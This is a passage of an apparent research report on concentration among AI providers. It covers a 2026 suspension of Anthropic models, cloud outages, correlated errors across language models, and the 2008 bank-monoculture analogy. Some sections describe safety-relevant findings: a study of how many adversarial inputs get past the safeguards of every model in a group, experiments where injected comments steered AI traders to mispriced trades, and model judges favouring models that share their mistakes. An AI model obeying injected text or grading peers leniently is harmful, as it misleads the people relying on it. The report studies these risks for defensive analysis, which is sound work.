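Three days is very little time for a bank to approve a new model, let alone rebuild a process around it. *Quantitative Analysis*, a study of the suspension, cites the research firm Forrester's view that direct losses were limited because customers had not yet integrated Fable deeply. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes, however, that some software automatically adopts a provider's newest model, so a company could have come to depend on Fable without anyone there deciding to use it. The law firm advised its clients to search their systems for settings that still pointed to the suspended models.

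Most users lost only some quality, since they could go back to the model they had used on Monday, at half Fable's price. Sources disagree on how much they lost. The Next Web reported that Fable had beaten GPT-5.5 on coding tests by more than ten points, while Kilo, which profits when customers try other models, found the two similar in overall coding ability. Fable also had a built-in fallback. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported that Opus 4.8 already answered most requests that the safeguards blocked, and that up to 5% of sessions involved such a handover.

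The organisations with Mythos probably lost more. Many had been using an earlier preview of it to find vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations that same month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). More than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban because it had taken the best models away from defenders. They complained that security work was delayed, but none reported that a product or service had stopped.

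For work that required this class of model, there was only one provider, regardless of the market-wide index. That changed within weeks, and by July 12 Willison (2026) regarded OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as clearly in the same class as Fable and Mythos. A provider can thus be easy to replace for ordinary tasks and almost impossible to replace for the hardest ones, and this can change much faster than a firm renews its contracts.

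### Where the traffic went

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tracked daily use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Anthropic's share of tokens fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable's launch to 17.6% in the last week of June. Over the same period, the share of GLM, a family of open models from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose to 6.7%. *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM gained most of the share that Anthropic lost.

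By its own numbers, the suspension can't explain most of the change in traffic, though some users did switch. Anthropic's traffic fell by about 0.3 trillion tokens a week between those two weeks, while GLM's grew by nearly six times as much. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, lost 4.3 percentage points of share, more than Anthropic's 3.1, though no government had taken action against its models. Z.ai had also released a new model, GLM-5.2, days after the suspension began, at a tenth of Fable's price, and it would surely have won customers without the suspension. Anthropic's traffic in late June was still about a fifth higher than in the week before Fable came out.

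The daily figures are better evidence of how fast users can switch. An older model, GLM-5.1, handled about 50 billion tokens on June 15 and 345 billion on June 17. By June 19 it was back to 67 billion because GLM-5.2 had taken over. A lot of work can evidently move from one model to another within 48 hours when a gateway manages the connection.

But most of those customers were presumably developers, and a hospital cannot switch so freely. Greenberg Traurig warned firms to check their customer commitments, data rules, validation procedures and sector regulations before rerouting work. A firm that could technically switch in an hour might need weeks to get permission, so it gains little from a second provider unless it has done these checks in advance.

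### One government, several providers

Customers who used Fable through Amazon's cloud lost access along with everyone else, although Amazon's servers were still working. The directive applied to the model, so having a second host didn't help. Customers with a second provider were better off because OpenAI, Google and the makers of open models could all keep operating.

That protection was weaker than it looked, because while Fable was offline the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI complied, and the wider release came in July. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the limited release as a government-mandated preview. For some weeks, two competing providers were both holding back their strongest models at the request of one government. OpenAI's customers suffered less because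 they had never had the new model and only had to wait longer for it.

The reason for the June directive could also have applied to other companies. Anthropic's tests indicated that rival models can do what alarmed the government. If so, a government that applied its standard evenly would have to restrict them all. Anthropic argued that this would halt new releases by every frontier provider. The company had an interest in making this argument, but its logic is sound, because a rule about what models can do will affect similar models together, whoever supplies them.

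A government can thus be a shared layer, just as a cloud can. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American, received 95% of API spending in Menlo's latest estimate. The effective number falls from about 2.4 to 1.1 when providers are counted by home government. Adding another American provider therefore does not lower the floor for orders of this kind.

Open models change this only partly. A firm that has already downloaded a model's weights can keep running them after an order to the developer, which is one reason Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, expected the suspension to help open models. But the most capable open models come from China, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, notes that the US government might bar American firms from using those too. A European firm that runs a Chinese model on its own machines is better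 protected from an American order than an Ohio firm with contracts at three American providers.

Governments can also make a provider unavailable by restricting its customers. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that the military then had to stop using the models, and contractors could no longer use them on government work. Anthropic's servers stayed up and its other customers noticed no disruption, but many organisations in one sector lost the same supplier for the same reason.

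Private disputes can have similar effects on a smaller scale. Tunguz reports that OpenAI cut off API access for Cursor, a popular programming tool, on November 12, 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor. OpenAI cited earlier breaches of contract. Programmers at thousands of firms with no part in the dispute may use a tool like this.

### Outages in 2025 and 2026

Technical outages are much shorter than the June suspension, and they come without political warning signs. The table lists some of the largest, with approximate durations. Most details come from the companies' own incident reports.

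| Date | What failed | How long | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 10, 2025 | OpenAI | most of a day | users of ChatGPT and the API |
| June 12, 2025 | Google Cloud, then parts of Cloudflare | several hours | Spotify, Discord and many others |
| October 20, 2025 | AWS, in northern Virginia | about 15 hours | banks, a tax authority, Snapchat, Perplexity |
| November 18, 2025 | Cloudflare | about 3 hours at its worst, nearly 6 in all | X, ChatGPT, Claude and many others |
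| December 5, 2025 | Cloudflare | 25 minutes | sites with about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic |
| March 2, 2026 | Anthropic's Claude apps | several hours | users of the website and apps, more than of the API |

In June 2025, many of OpenAI's servers lost their network connection after a routine operating system update, and its services failed. As in the simple case from the arithmetic, one provider's failure caused trouble for all its customers on the same day, but not for customers of other providers. A company with a tested alternative could have kept working.

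The AWS failure reached much further. Amazon traced it to a fault in the software that maintains internet addresses for one of its databases. The fault left the database without a usable address, so the programs that depended on it, including many of Amazon's own services, couldn't find it. Customers of Lloyds Bank in Britain had trouble with their accounts, and the British tax authority's website, Snapchat and the AI search company Perplexity also had problems. These organisations have almost nothing in common except that they rely, directly or indirectly, on data centres in Virginia. The failure had little to do with AI, but it is the clearest example in the table of a common cause disrupting separate industries at once.

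The Cloudflare failure of November 2025 is more informative about AI providers. Cloudflare sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up traffic and blocking attacks. A file it used to recognise automated visitors grew too large for its software, which then crashed across its network. ChatGPT and Claude became hard to reach through their websites, so someone with subscriptions to both would have been little better off than someone with one. A firm whose software reached a model without going through Cloudflare could carry on.

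Shared layers can also depend on one another. When Google Cloud failed in June 2025, a Cloudflare storage service failed too, because Cloudflare had built part of that service on Google's cloud. A customer who had chosen the two companies believing they were independent would have been mistaken, and could hardly have known beforehand.

The example above assumed a shared layer that fails about once in three years. The table lists four cloud or network failures from 2025 alone. None stopped every AI provider, and most ended within hours. They therefore don't show that the true floor is higher than 0.1% of days, but they make it hard to believe that the floor is negligible.

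A table of outages also omits silent degradation. In August and early September 2025, three separate bugs in Anthropic's systems made some of Claude's answers worse, and the company took weeks to find and fix them all. In the worst hour, one of the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model. A firm that switches only when its provider stops responding would not have switched.

### When users crowd onto a rival

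The arithmetic so far treats the providers' own faults as independent. They might not be, because customers of a failed provider will switch to others and could overload them. If one of ten equal providers goes down and all its users move, each of the other nine has to carry 11% more work. If one of three goes down, the other two must each carry 50% more. If Anthropic went down, the remaining providers would have to carry 2.2 times their usual load, based on Menlo's September 2026 spending shares. Spending is only a rough guide to load, and not everyone would move, but few computing services keep that much capacity idle.

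Concentration can cause joint failure in two ways. More firms depend on the provider that fails first, and that provider's failure is more likely to overwhelm the providers still working. A firm that never used the failed provider could then lose service as well.

There is little evidence that an outage at one AI provider has overloaded others. On June 4, 2024, ChatGPT went down for several hours, and Claude and Perplexity had trouble later that day. TechCrunch suggested that users leaving ChatGPT might have overloaded the other two, but the companies didn't confirm it. The Claude outage of March 2026 followed a rush of new users, many of whom had left ChatGPT over OpenAI's dealings with the Pentagon, and Anthropic spoke of unprecedented demand. That episode suggests that many users switching at once can strain a rival, although a boycott rather than an outage caused the switching, and the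 rush lasted days.

The June 2026 suspension was too mild to be a good test. Anthropic's other models stayed up, so Fable users could switch to Opus 4.8, and turning off Fable presumably freed some of the machines that had been running it. OpenRouter's total traffic rose from about 29 trillion tokens in the launch week to 32 trillion in each of the next two weeks, which is modest growth for a market that was already expanding. But there wasn't much spare capacity that summer. Willison notes that Anthropic had at first limited subscribers' use of Fable because it was unsure it had enough computing power. If all of Claude had been unavailable for 18 days, OpenAI and Google would have had to find room for a large part of Anthropic's customers at short notice.

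### What the record says about joint failure

The second premise was that low provider diversity makes joint failure more likely. The arithmetic supports this if "joint failure" means a failure that stops a large share of firms at once, and if large providers are not much more reliable than small ones. It does not show that a concentrated market has more failures in total.

The incidents support a narrower version of the premise. When OpenAI failed, its customers failed together, and a more diverse market would have reduced the number affected. But the technical failures that reached the most industries began at AWS and Cloudflare, whose infrastructure AI providers rely on, and an index of provider diversity would not have captured either risk. Diversity did offer some protection against the June directive, because customers could switch to other providers, but only as long as the same government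 did not act against those providers too.

None of these incidents caused lasting failure across industries. The AWS outage disrupted the widest range of organisations but was over within a day. The suspension of Fable lasted far longer, but the product was three days old and had a close substitute from the same company. The suspension's most durable effect may have been on customers' planning. Kahn wrote in July that it had forced them to recognise that relying on American frontier models for anything essential might be unwise, at least without a fallback.

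This record is too short to offer much reassurance. If a lasting failure across industries had a 10% chance of happening each year, two years would pass without one 81% of the time. Ramp's counts of paying firms indicate that dependence is also growing. An order like June's that covered every Claude model would now affect many more firms, and many of them would have had far longer than three days to build their work around those models.

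## Whether models from different providers make the same mistakes

Customers find out within minutes when a provider goes down, but they may never find out that a model running normally is giving wrong answers. Suppose several hospitals use AI models from different companies to flag dangerous drug combinations, and every model misses the same rare combination. Nobody switches to a backup because no server has failed, and the backup would miss the combination too.

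Diversity among providers protects against correlated failure only if their models make different mistakes. Researchers have tested this since 2025, mostly by giving many models the same questions and checking whether they get the same ones wrong.

### The error that does not average out

Suppose banks use AI models to value houses, and a typical valuation is $20,000 too high or too low. If the models' errors are independent, they largely cancel across the market. The average error of ten models is typically about $6,300, and the average error of a thousand is about $630. If the models tend to overvalue the same houses, their errors cancel much less.

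Let each of $N$ models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ (the square of the typical error), and let the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$. The average of the $N$ errors has variance

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\sigma^2$$

This comes from adding $N$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $N(N-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$, then dividing by $N^2$. The term divided by $N$ shrinks as models are added, but the $\rho\sigma^2$ term doesn't depend on $N$, so adding models can't reduce the variance below $\rho\sigma^2$. With a correlation of 0.5, the average error of ten models is typically $14,800, and even a million models could not bring it below $14,100.

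The errors of $N$ correlated models therefore average out only as well as those of $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$ independent models, a number that never exceeds $1/\rho$. This number equals the similarity-weighted effective number from earlier when all providers are used equally and the similarity between them is the correlation $\rho$.

Many decisions are simply right or wrong, and for these Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models are both wrong. If they err with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, it is

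$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Evidence that models' errors are becoming more correlated does not by itself show that joint failure is becoming more common, because the models may also be making fewer errors. Two models that are each wrong on 10% of cases would both be wrong on 1% of cases if their errors were independent, and on 5.5% if the correlation were 0.5. If each model improved until it was wrong on only 5% of cases, while the correlation rose to 0.7, both would be wrong on 3.6% of cases.

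### How often models share a wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It uses more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, and measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, which supplied 71 of the models, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

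Models can agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict just because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both know the right answer will also appear to share a mistake. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found another trivial cause, a preference for certain answer letters. This was the largest pattern in errors across 24 models beyond overall skill, and it depended on one very small model.

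Open-ended questions avoid the problem of letters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models to estimate quantities. Errors correlated at 0.59 between different models, so 30 answers, each from a different model, would be worth about 1.65 independent ones. Repeated answers from a single model correlated at 0.91, so 30 of them would be worth about 1.1. Asking a different model was therefore only slightly better than asking the same one again. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having wrong answers in the key, but removing them changed the shared error only slightly.

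Models' mistakes also seem to become more alike as the models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much models agree beyond what chance would produce given their accuracy. This correction is needed because two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors were independent. The measure also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. However, the tests were all multiple-choice, and the study covered only models whose weights anyone could download in early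 2025.

Some evidence points the other way. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.90 among most of them. But Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other and less than 0.20 with the rest. If that result holds up, the best models do not always converge, and two of the largest providers would offer real protection against each other's mistakes on such tasks. But the low correlations may also reflect how little the two models deviated, since small deviations are mostly noise.

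### Does changing provider help?

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much more often two models agree when both are wrong if they come from the same company. On Helm, a shared company adds about 2 percentage points. Accuracy has a much larger effect there, with agreement rising from about 60% to 74% when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company adds about 7 points and a shared base architecture about 8, while the same increase in accuracy adds 5. Whether a deployer gains from changing provider therefore depends partly on which models it is choosing between.

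Models from different providers occasionally make almost identical mistakes. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of all questions, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. Counting them as two separate sources would overstate how independent their mistakes are.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found no detectable effect of sharing a provider on how similar two models' mistakes were. The researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, along with recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they subtracted the part of its trading that responded to the gap, then compared what remained across all 21 pairs of models.

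The correlation was higher for more capable pairs of models, and capability scores explained roughly half of the variation between pairs. A shared provider did not predict correlation (p = 0.39 with one measure of capability and 0.28 with the other). The remaining behaviour had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging many models could not lower this below 0.010, so diversification could remove only about half of the variance.

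Twenty-one pairs is a small sample, and because each of the seven models appears in six pairs, it provides less evidence than 21 independent pairs would. The finding about providers depends on only three pairs with a shared provider, since the paper lists two models each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and any seven of them include three such pairs. A comparison based on three pairs could easily miss an effect as small as the one Kim and colleagues measured.

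The floor is also an imperfect measure of shared mistakes. The behaviour left after subtracting the response to the gap includes sensible reactions to analysts' views, which good traders would share. Weak models may also have lower correlations simply because their answers are noisier. Ross and colleagues report one floor for the whole set of models, so although correlation rises with capability in their panel, their results don't show whether the floor does too.

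Studies with larger samples do find an effect of shared origin. Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open models to judge whether claims were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models from nine provider families on questions with checkable answers.

| Test | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
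|---|---|---|
| True or false claims (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Mixed questions (Chen) | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Harder questions (Chen) | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Someone who diversifies across families can gain only the difference between the two columns. In the first row, moving from one family to very many would lower the floor from 36% of a single model's variance to 26%. In the last row, the floor would hardly change.

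The benefit is even smaller when measured by how often two models are both wrong. Gorbett and colleagues found that two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. The order reversed under another way of reading the verdicts. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, mostly because some models were much more accurate than others. A hospital that wants a second model to check the first would therefore gain more from choosing an accurate model than from choosing one made by another company.

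The choice of checker matters because a second model can create false confidence: if it shares the first model's error, the two will agree and the error may go uninvestigated. Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for accuracy.

### When every model fails

Correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all the models in a market fail together. Suppose that three models are each wrong on half of questions and that no two have correlated errors. If their errors are fully independent, all three are wrong together on an eighth of questions. But if the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, all three are wrong together on a quarter of questions, even though each pair is still uncorrelated.

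Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers for joint failures on 330 competition mathematics problems. All the models got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong, about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted. That is a small number of problems, and the margin of error runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A few mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the count, since every model would appear to fail those problems.

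The format of the test made a large difference. When models had to write their own answers, as most deployers ask them to, instead of choosing from a list, all of them failed on the same 12.7% of graduate-level science questions. With a list of options, some models will pick the right one by luck, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often all the models fail the same question.

If every model fails on a problem, the problem might be very hard, and more diverse models would not have solved it either. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, analyse a case where diversity would help. They consider several models trained on one dataset, and separate errors caused by randomness in training from those caused by gaps in the data. Retraining can fix the first kind, because another run may turn out differently, but not the second, because every run uses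 data with the same cases missing.

Suppose a drug interaction affects one patient in 10,000. A dataset of 10,000 patients' records has about a 37% chance of containing no case of it. If ten companies train on that dataset, there is the same 37% chance that none of their models is trained on a case. If each company collects its own 10,000 records, the chance that all ten datasets lack a case is about one in 22,000. Real providers are somewhere between these extremes, as their training data overlap heavily but are not identical.

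### Forecasts, and the people who might correct them

If models share a mistake, a deployer can still turn to people, provided that people do not make the same mistake. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, examined both sides of this with questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, three such models count as 1.2 independent forecasters. (Spiro gives 1.3, which is the limit for infinitely many.)

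Some of the models may have known the outcomes from their training data, but excluding the cases where this was most likely left the correlation at 0.78. The bigger problem is that the study defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. The 0.77 correlation therefore combines shared misjudgement with shared bad luck, and probably overstates how similar the models' mistakes are.

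To see whether the models' errors had spread to people, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards both what the models would later predict and what happened. After controlling for the movement towards what happened, Spiro detected no influence from the models. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it cannot rule out a modest influence. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and were much more accurate than these 2024 models. People with less practice might defer to a model more readily.

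Spiro also compared errors by topic and found that, before ChatGPT, people and models overestimated the likelihood of events in much the same areas, especially technology. The comparison covers only five topics, so it is weak evidence, but it is consistent with models having learned their biases from human writing. If they did, handing work back to people would restore the service after an outage but might not correct a shared bias.

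### The same false information for every model

Models can also fail together because they all receive the same bad input. In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues simulated a market in one asset, with some AI traders and some who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. They ran the simulation separately with models from Anthropic and Google. The price followed the true value more closely as the share of AI traders rose, because the models agreed with one another and were right.

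The researchers then gave every AI trader eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed estimate of value was 25–30% too high. When AI models did all the trading, the price was now typically five to seven times as far from the true value as when all the traders acted at random. With neutral comments, every trade had moved the price in the right direction. With the false comments, the share of trades that did so fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three.

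The comments also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly tests whether they follow instructions. The researchers ran each condition just three times. Each simulated market contained only one model, so they did not test whether a mixture of providers would have done better. A mixture might not have helped much, since all three models went wrong when they read the same comments.

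Models from different providers could make the same mistakes if they rely on the same information. Banks with different AI providers could still subscribe to the same news service, and hospitals could use the same drug database. A false entry in either source could lead to errors in every model that relies on it, even if each model reasons correctly from the information it receives.

### Weaknesses inherited from a common teacher

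Developers often use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is a cheap way to improve a model, but models trained on the same teacher may acquire the same weaknesses. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) measure shared weaknesses by counting how many different malicious inputs an attacker would need to get past the safeguards of every model in a group. One input is enough if all the models share a weakness, but the attacker needs up to one per model if their weaknesses differ.

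Researchers trained two groups of open models on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and then on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the average number of inputs needed to defeat a whole group.

| Group | Before | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, five of them Qwen | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five providers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

Training of this kind can also weaken each model individually, which would lower these numbers even if the models' weaknesses stayed separate. But in a group of ten small models, the measure fell by 15% while individual models' resistance to attacks fell by only 5%, so weaker safeguards alone probably don't explain the change. The numbers are estimates, because a better search might find inputs that defeat more models at once. The models tested were also much smaller than the ones most firms buy.

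These experiments come closer to showing a cause than the leaderboard comparisons do, because they follow the same models before and after a change. The number of providers in each group stayed the same throughout, so a regulator who only counted companies would not have noticed that attacks had become easier.

### The case for monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan argue that a shared hiring algorithm shuts out no more people than several different algorithms would, but their argument depends on the number of jobs being fixed. The number of wrong diagnoses or wrong house valuations has no similar limit. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that hiring is special in this way and leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

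An experiment by Kim and colleagues shows how much this assumption matters. In it, 20 simulated firms each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When the firms used AI models picked at random from 20, about 20% got none, though some of those may have been poor candidates. But when places were fixed at one job per firm, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model.

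People who argue for diversity often assume that separate algorithms make independent mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan reply that algorithms trained on overlapping data will not, and the experiments above mostly support them. This weakens the case for adding providers, but it also means that shared mistakes could cause joint failure even in a market with many providers.

Combining many algorithms into one works well when the models estimate a number. If ten banks share the average of ten models' valuations, the average error across the market is the same as if each bank used a different model, and each bank's own error is usually smaller. For yes-or-no decisions, a shared majority vote keeps a mistake made by three of the ten models from reaching any bank, but spreads a mistake made by seven to all ten. Voting can't help when every model is wrong, and the company that runs the combined system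 would be another supplier that could have an outage.

They also argue that competition limits the damage, because a firm can profit by spotting good candidates whom its rivals' shared algorithm overlooks. This could work for lenders too, since a bank gains if it recognises a safe borrower whom others have refused. The argument is much less convincing for hospitals, because a hospital wants its model to be right and gains nothing if the model is wrong about different patients than other hospitals' models are.

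They also make two points about how long a shared mistake lasts. They prove that, in a simple model of learning by trial, groups with separate information are more likely to discover the best option in the long run than one group that shares everything. If every hospital's model dismisses a treatment, nobody may use it often enough to learn that it works. But concentration also has an advantage that the outage arithmetic leaves out. They note that problems may be easier to detect and correct when one algorithm makes all the decisions. A single provider can fix its model for every customer on the same day, whereas a mistake in ten providers' models needs ten repairs.

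### What a count of providers misses

The outage formula can show how much provider shares matter for shared mistakes. Suppose that firms with the same provider all make the same mistakes, and that the mistakes of different providers have correlation $\rho$. The concentration index $H$ in that formula is then replaced by

$$H + (1-H)\rho$$

$H$ rose sharply between Menlo's last two estimates. For outages that are independent across providers, this increased the typical swing in the number of firms failing at once from 53% to 64% of its single-provider level. For mistakes with a correlation of 0.5 across providers, the swing increased only from 80% to 84% of that level, because it was already large.

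The danger can also increase without any change in the effective number of providers. If the correlation rose from 0.5 to 0.7 while every provider kept its September share, the swing would grow from 84% to 91% of the single-provider level. That is a larger increase than the one caused by a year of concentration.

Counting providers can also overstate the danger, because deployers add their own instructions, documents and human checks. Two hospitals with the same provider may therefore make somewhat different mistakes. The experiments remove most of this variety by giving every model the same questions in nearly the same words. None of them measured how often real firms' systems fail together, so the correlation between deployed products could be lower or higher than in the tests.

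Behavioural diversity can be estimated without waiting for failures. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected the responses of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' responses together, since responses with a similar structure compress better as a pair. On each of ten separate tests, pairs that differed more by this measure were less likely to share wrong answers, though the relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. The method requires neither the correct answers nor access to a model's inner workings, so a regulator could apply it to any model on sale. To measure diversity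 across a whole industry, the regulator would also have to find out which firms use which model.

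## What happened to diversity in finance before 2008

Before 2008, American lenders made many subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit, and banks turned them into securities that investors around the world bought. When borrowers stopped paying, the securities lost value and banks stopped trusting one another. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008. The mortgage losses explain why some banks got into trouble, but they don't by themselves explain why 23 of the largest European and American banks lost at least 90% of their market value in about two years.

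One explanation for the 2008 crash is that the banks had become too alike. Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, made this case in *Rethinking the financial network* (2009), a speech he gave seven months after Lehman failed. The third premise, that a loss of diversity preceded the crash, draws heavily on his account.

### How diversification made banks alike

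The argument starts with sensible decisions by individual firms. A bank that lends only to home buyers in one town will fail if the town's economy does. It can reduce that risk by selling some of its loans and buying slices of other lenders' loans, or by entering new lines of business. In the decade before the crisis, banks did both. They bundled loans into securities to sell, and they moved into whatever was earning the most at the time, such as lending to heavily indebted companies, trading with their own money, or dealing in CDOs (securities backed by pools of other debt).

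Competition then pushed firms of every type into the same businesses, as they tried to match their rivals' return on equity, which is profit as a share of shareholders' money. Savings cooperatives became commercial banks, commercial banks went into investment banking, and investment banks built trading desks that were in effect hedge funds, the lightly regulated funds that invest for institutions and the wealthy. Each firm's mix of business became more varied, but the mixes converged because each firm was adding what the others already had. The ninety firms in the earlier example that all split their work among the same three AI providers are in the same position.

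Rules and methods for managing risk made firms even more alike, and Haldane described the result as "everyone playing the same game at the same time". Basel II, an international agreement on how much capital banks must hold, tied that amount to credit ratings, which gave every bank the same reason to prefer the same highly rated securities. Banks also relied on similar value-at-risk models, which estimate the loss a portfolio should exceed only on rare days.

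Basel II can hardly have made banks alike in 2004. The European Union began applying it only in 2007, and large American banks were still preparing for it when Lehman failed. Value-at-risk models fit the timing better because banks had used them since the 1990s.

Haldane supported the argument with a parallel from fisheries. In coastal waters with many species, as few as 10% of fish species have collapsed, meaning that their numbers fell by more than 90%. In waters with few species, as many as 60% have collapsed. The fisheries evidence compares many ecosystems with different levels of diversity, but for finance Haldane had only one global system, which broke down, and no more diverse system to compare it with.

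### Three banks and three assets

Two years later, Haldane and May, in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, gave the argument a mathematical form. Suppose that there are $N$ banks and $N$ unrelated types of asset, and that each asset has a small chance $\varepsilon$ of losing so much value that a bank holding nothing else would fail. If each bank holds a different asset, any given bank fails with probability $\varepsilon$, and all of them fail together with probability $\varepsilon^N$. If every bank instead holds an equal slice of every asset, the banks are identical, so they all survive or all fail. The chance that they fail is

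$$\frac{N^N\varepsilon^N}{N!}$$

This expression holds if an asset's final value is equally likely to be anything between zero and its full price, and if a bank fails when its holdings are worth less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of that price. The table shows the results for three banks and a 10% chance of ruin per asset.

| | Each bank holds one asset | Every bank holds a third of each |
|---|---|---|
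| A given bank fails | 10% | 0.45% |
| All three fail | 0.1% | 0.45% |
| Average number of failures | 0.30 | 0.014 |

Diversification makes each bank far safer but makes the collapse of the whole system four and a half times as likely. No bank has a reason to object, because each sees only its own risk of failure, shown in the first row.

Haldane and May treat the identical banks as the worse case, but the table isn't enough to show that they are. Identical holdings cut the average number of failures by more than 95%, because gains on one asset can cover losses on another, whereas moving firms between providers in the outage arithmetic left the average unchanged. If two failures are twice as bad as one, losing all three banks has to be about 85 times as bad as losing one before separate holdings are better. That could well be true of banking, since a country with no working banks can't pay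 its wages, but it is a judgement about the harm done by a total collapse, which the model doesn't measure.

The model also makes diversification look more effective by assuming that its assets are independent. Mortgages in Florida and California looked like separate risks until house prices fell in both. If the three assets always rose and fell together, each bank would have a 10% chance of failing whatever it held, and all three banks would always fail together. Neither diversifying each bank's holdings nor making the banks differ from one another would reduce the risk.

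Other scientists disagreed about how far to trust such a simple model. According to Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets--and make them more stable?*, the physicist Neil Johnson wanted rigorous statistical testing before anyone based policy on it, and asked whether people would fly in a paper plane scaled up to the size of a 747. The economist Thomas Lux thought it essential to use what researchers already knew about networks.

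Haldane and May repeatedly called their models oversimplified and described their evidence as tentative. They noted that the world's five largest banks had held a growing share of assets over ten years and were in trouble, while the top five hedge funds were less dominant in their field and in much less trouble. In the 2009 speech, however, hedge funds were an example of firms that "hunted as a pack". Both claims can be true, because the first is about the size of the largest firms and the second is about how similarly firms behave. Firms in an unconcentrated field can still behave alike, so concentration is not a reliable measure of similarity.

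### What the correlations can show

Haldane's 2009 speech compared the returns of large complex financial institutions, other banks, insurers and hedge funds. The correlation between those returns averaged more than 0.9 throughout 2004 to 2007, which he described as near-cloning.

A correlation above 0.9 between sectors can occur even when firms differ a good deal from one another, because it compares sector averages, and averaging removes most of what makes firms different. Suppose that any two financial firms, in the same sector or not, have returns with a correlation of only 0.3. By the formula for correlated errors, the average return of fifty banks and the average return of fifty insurers would then have a correlation of about 0.96.

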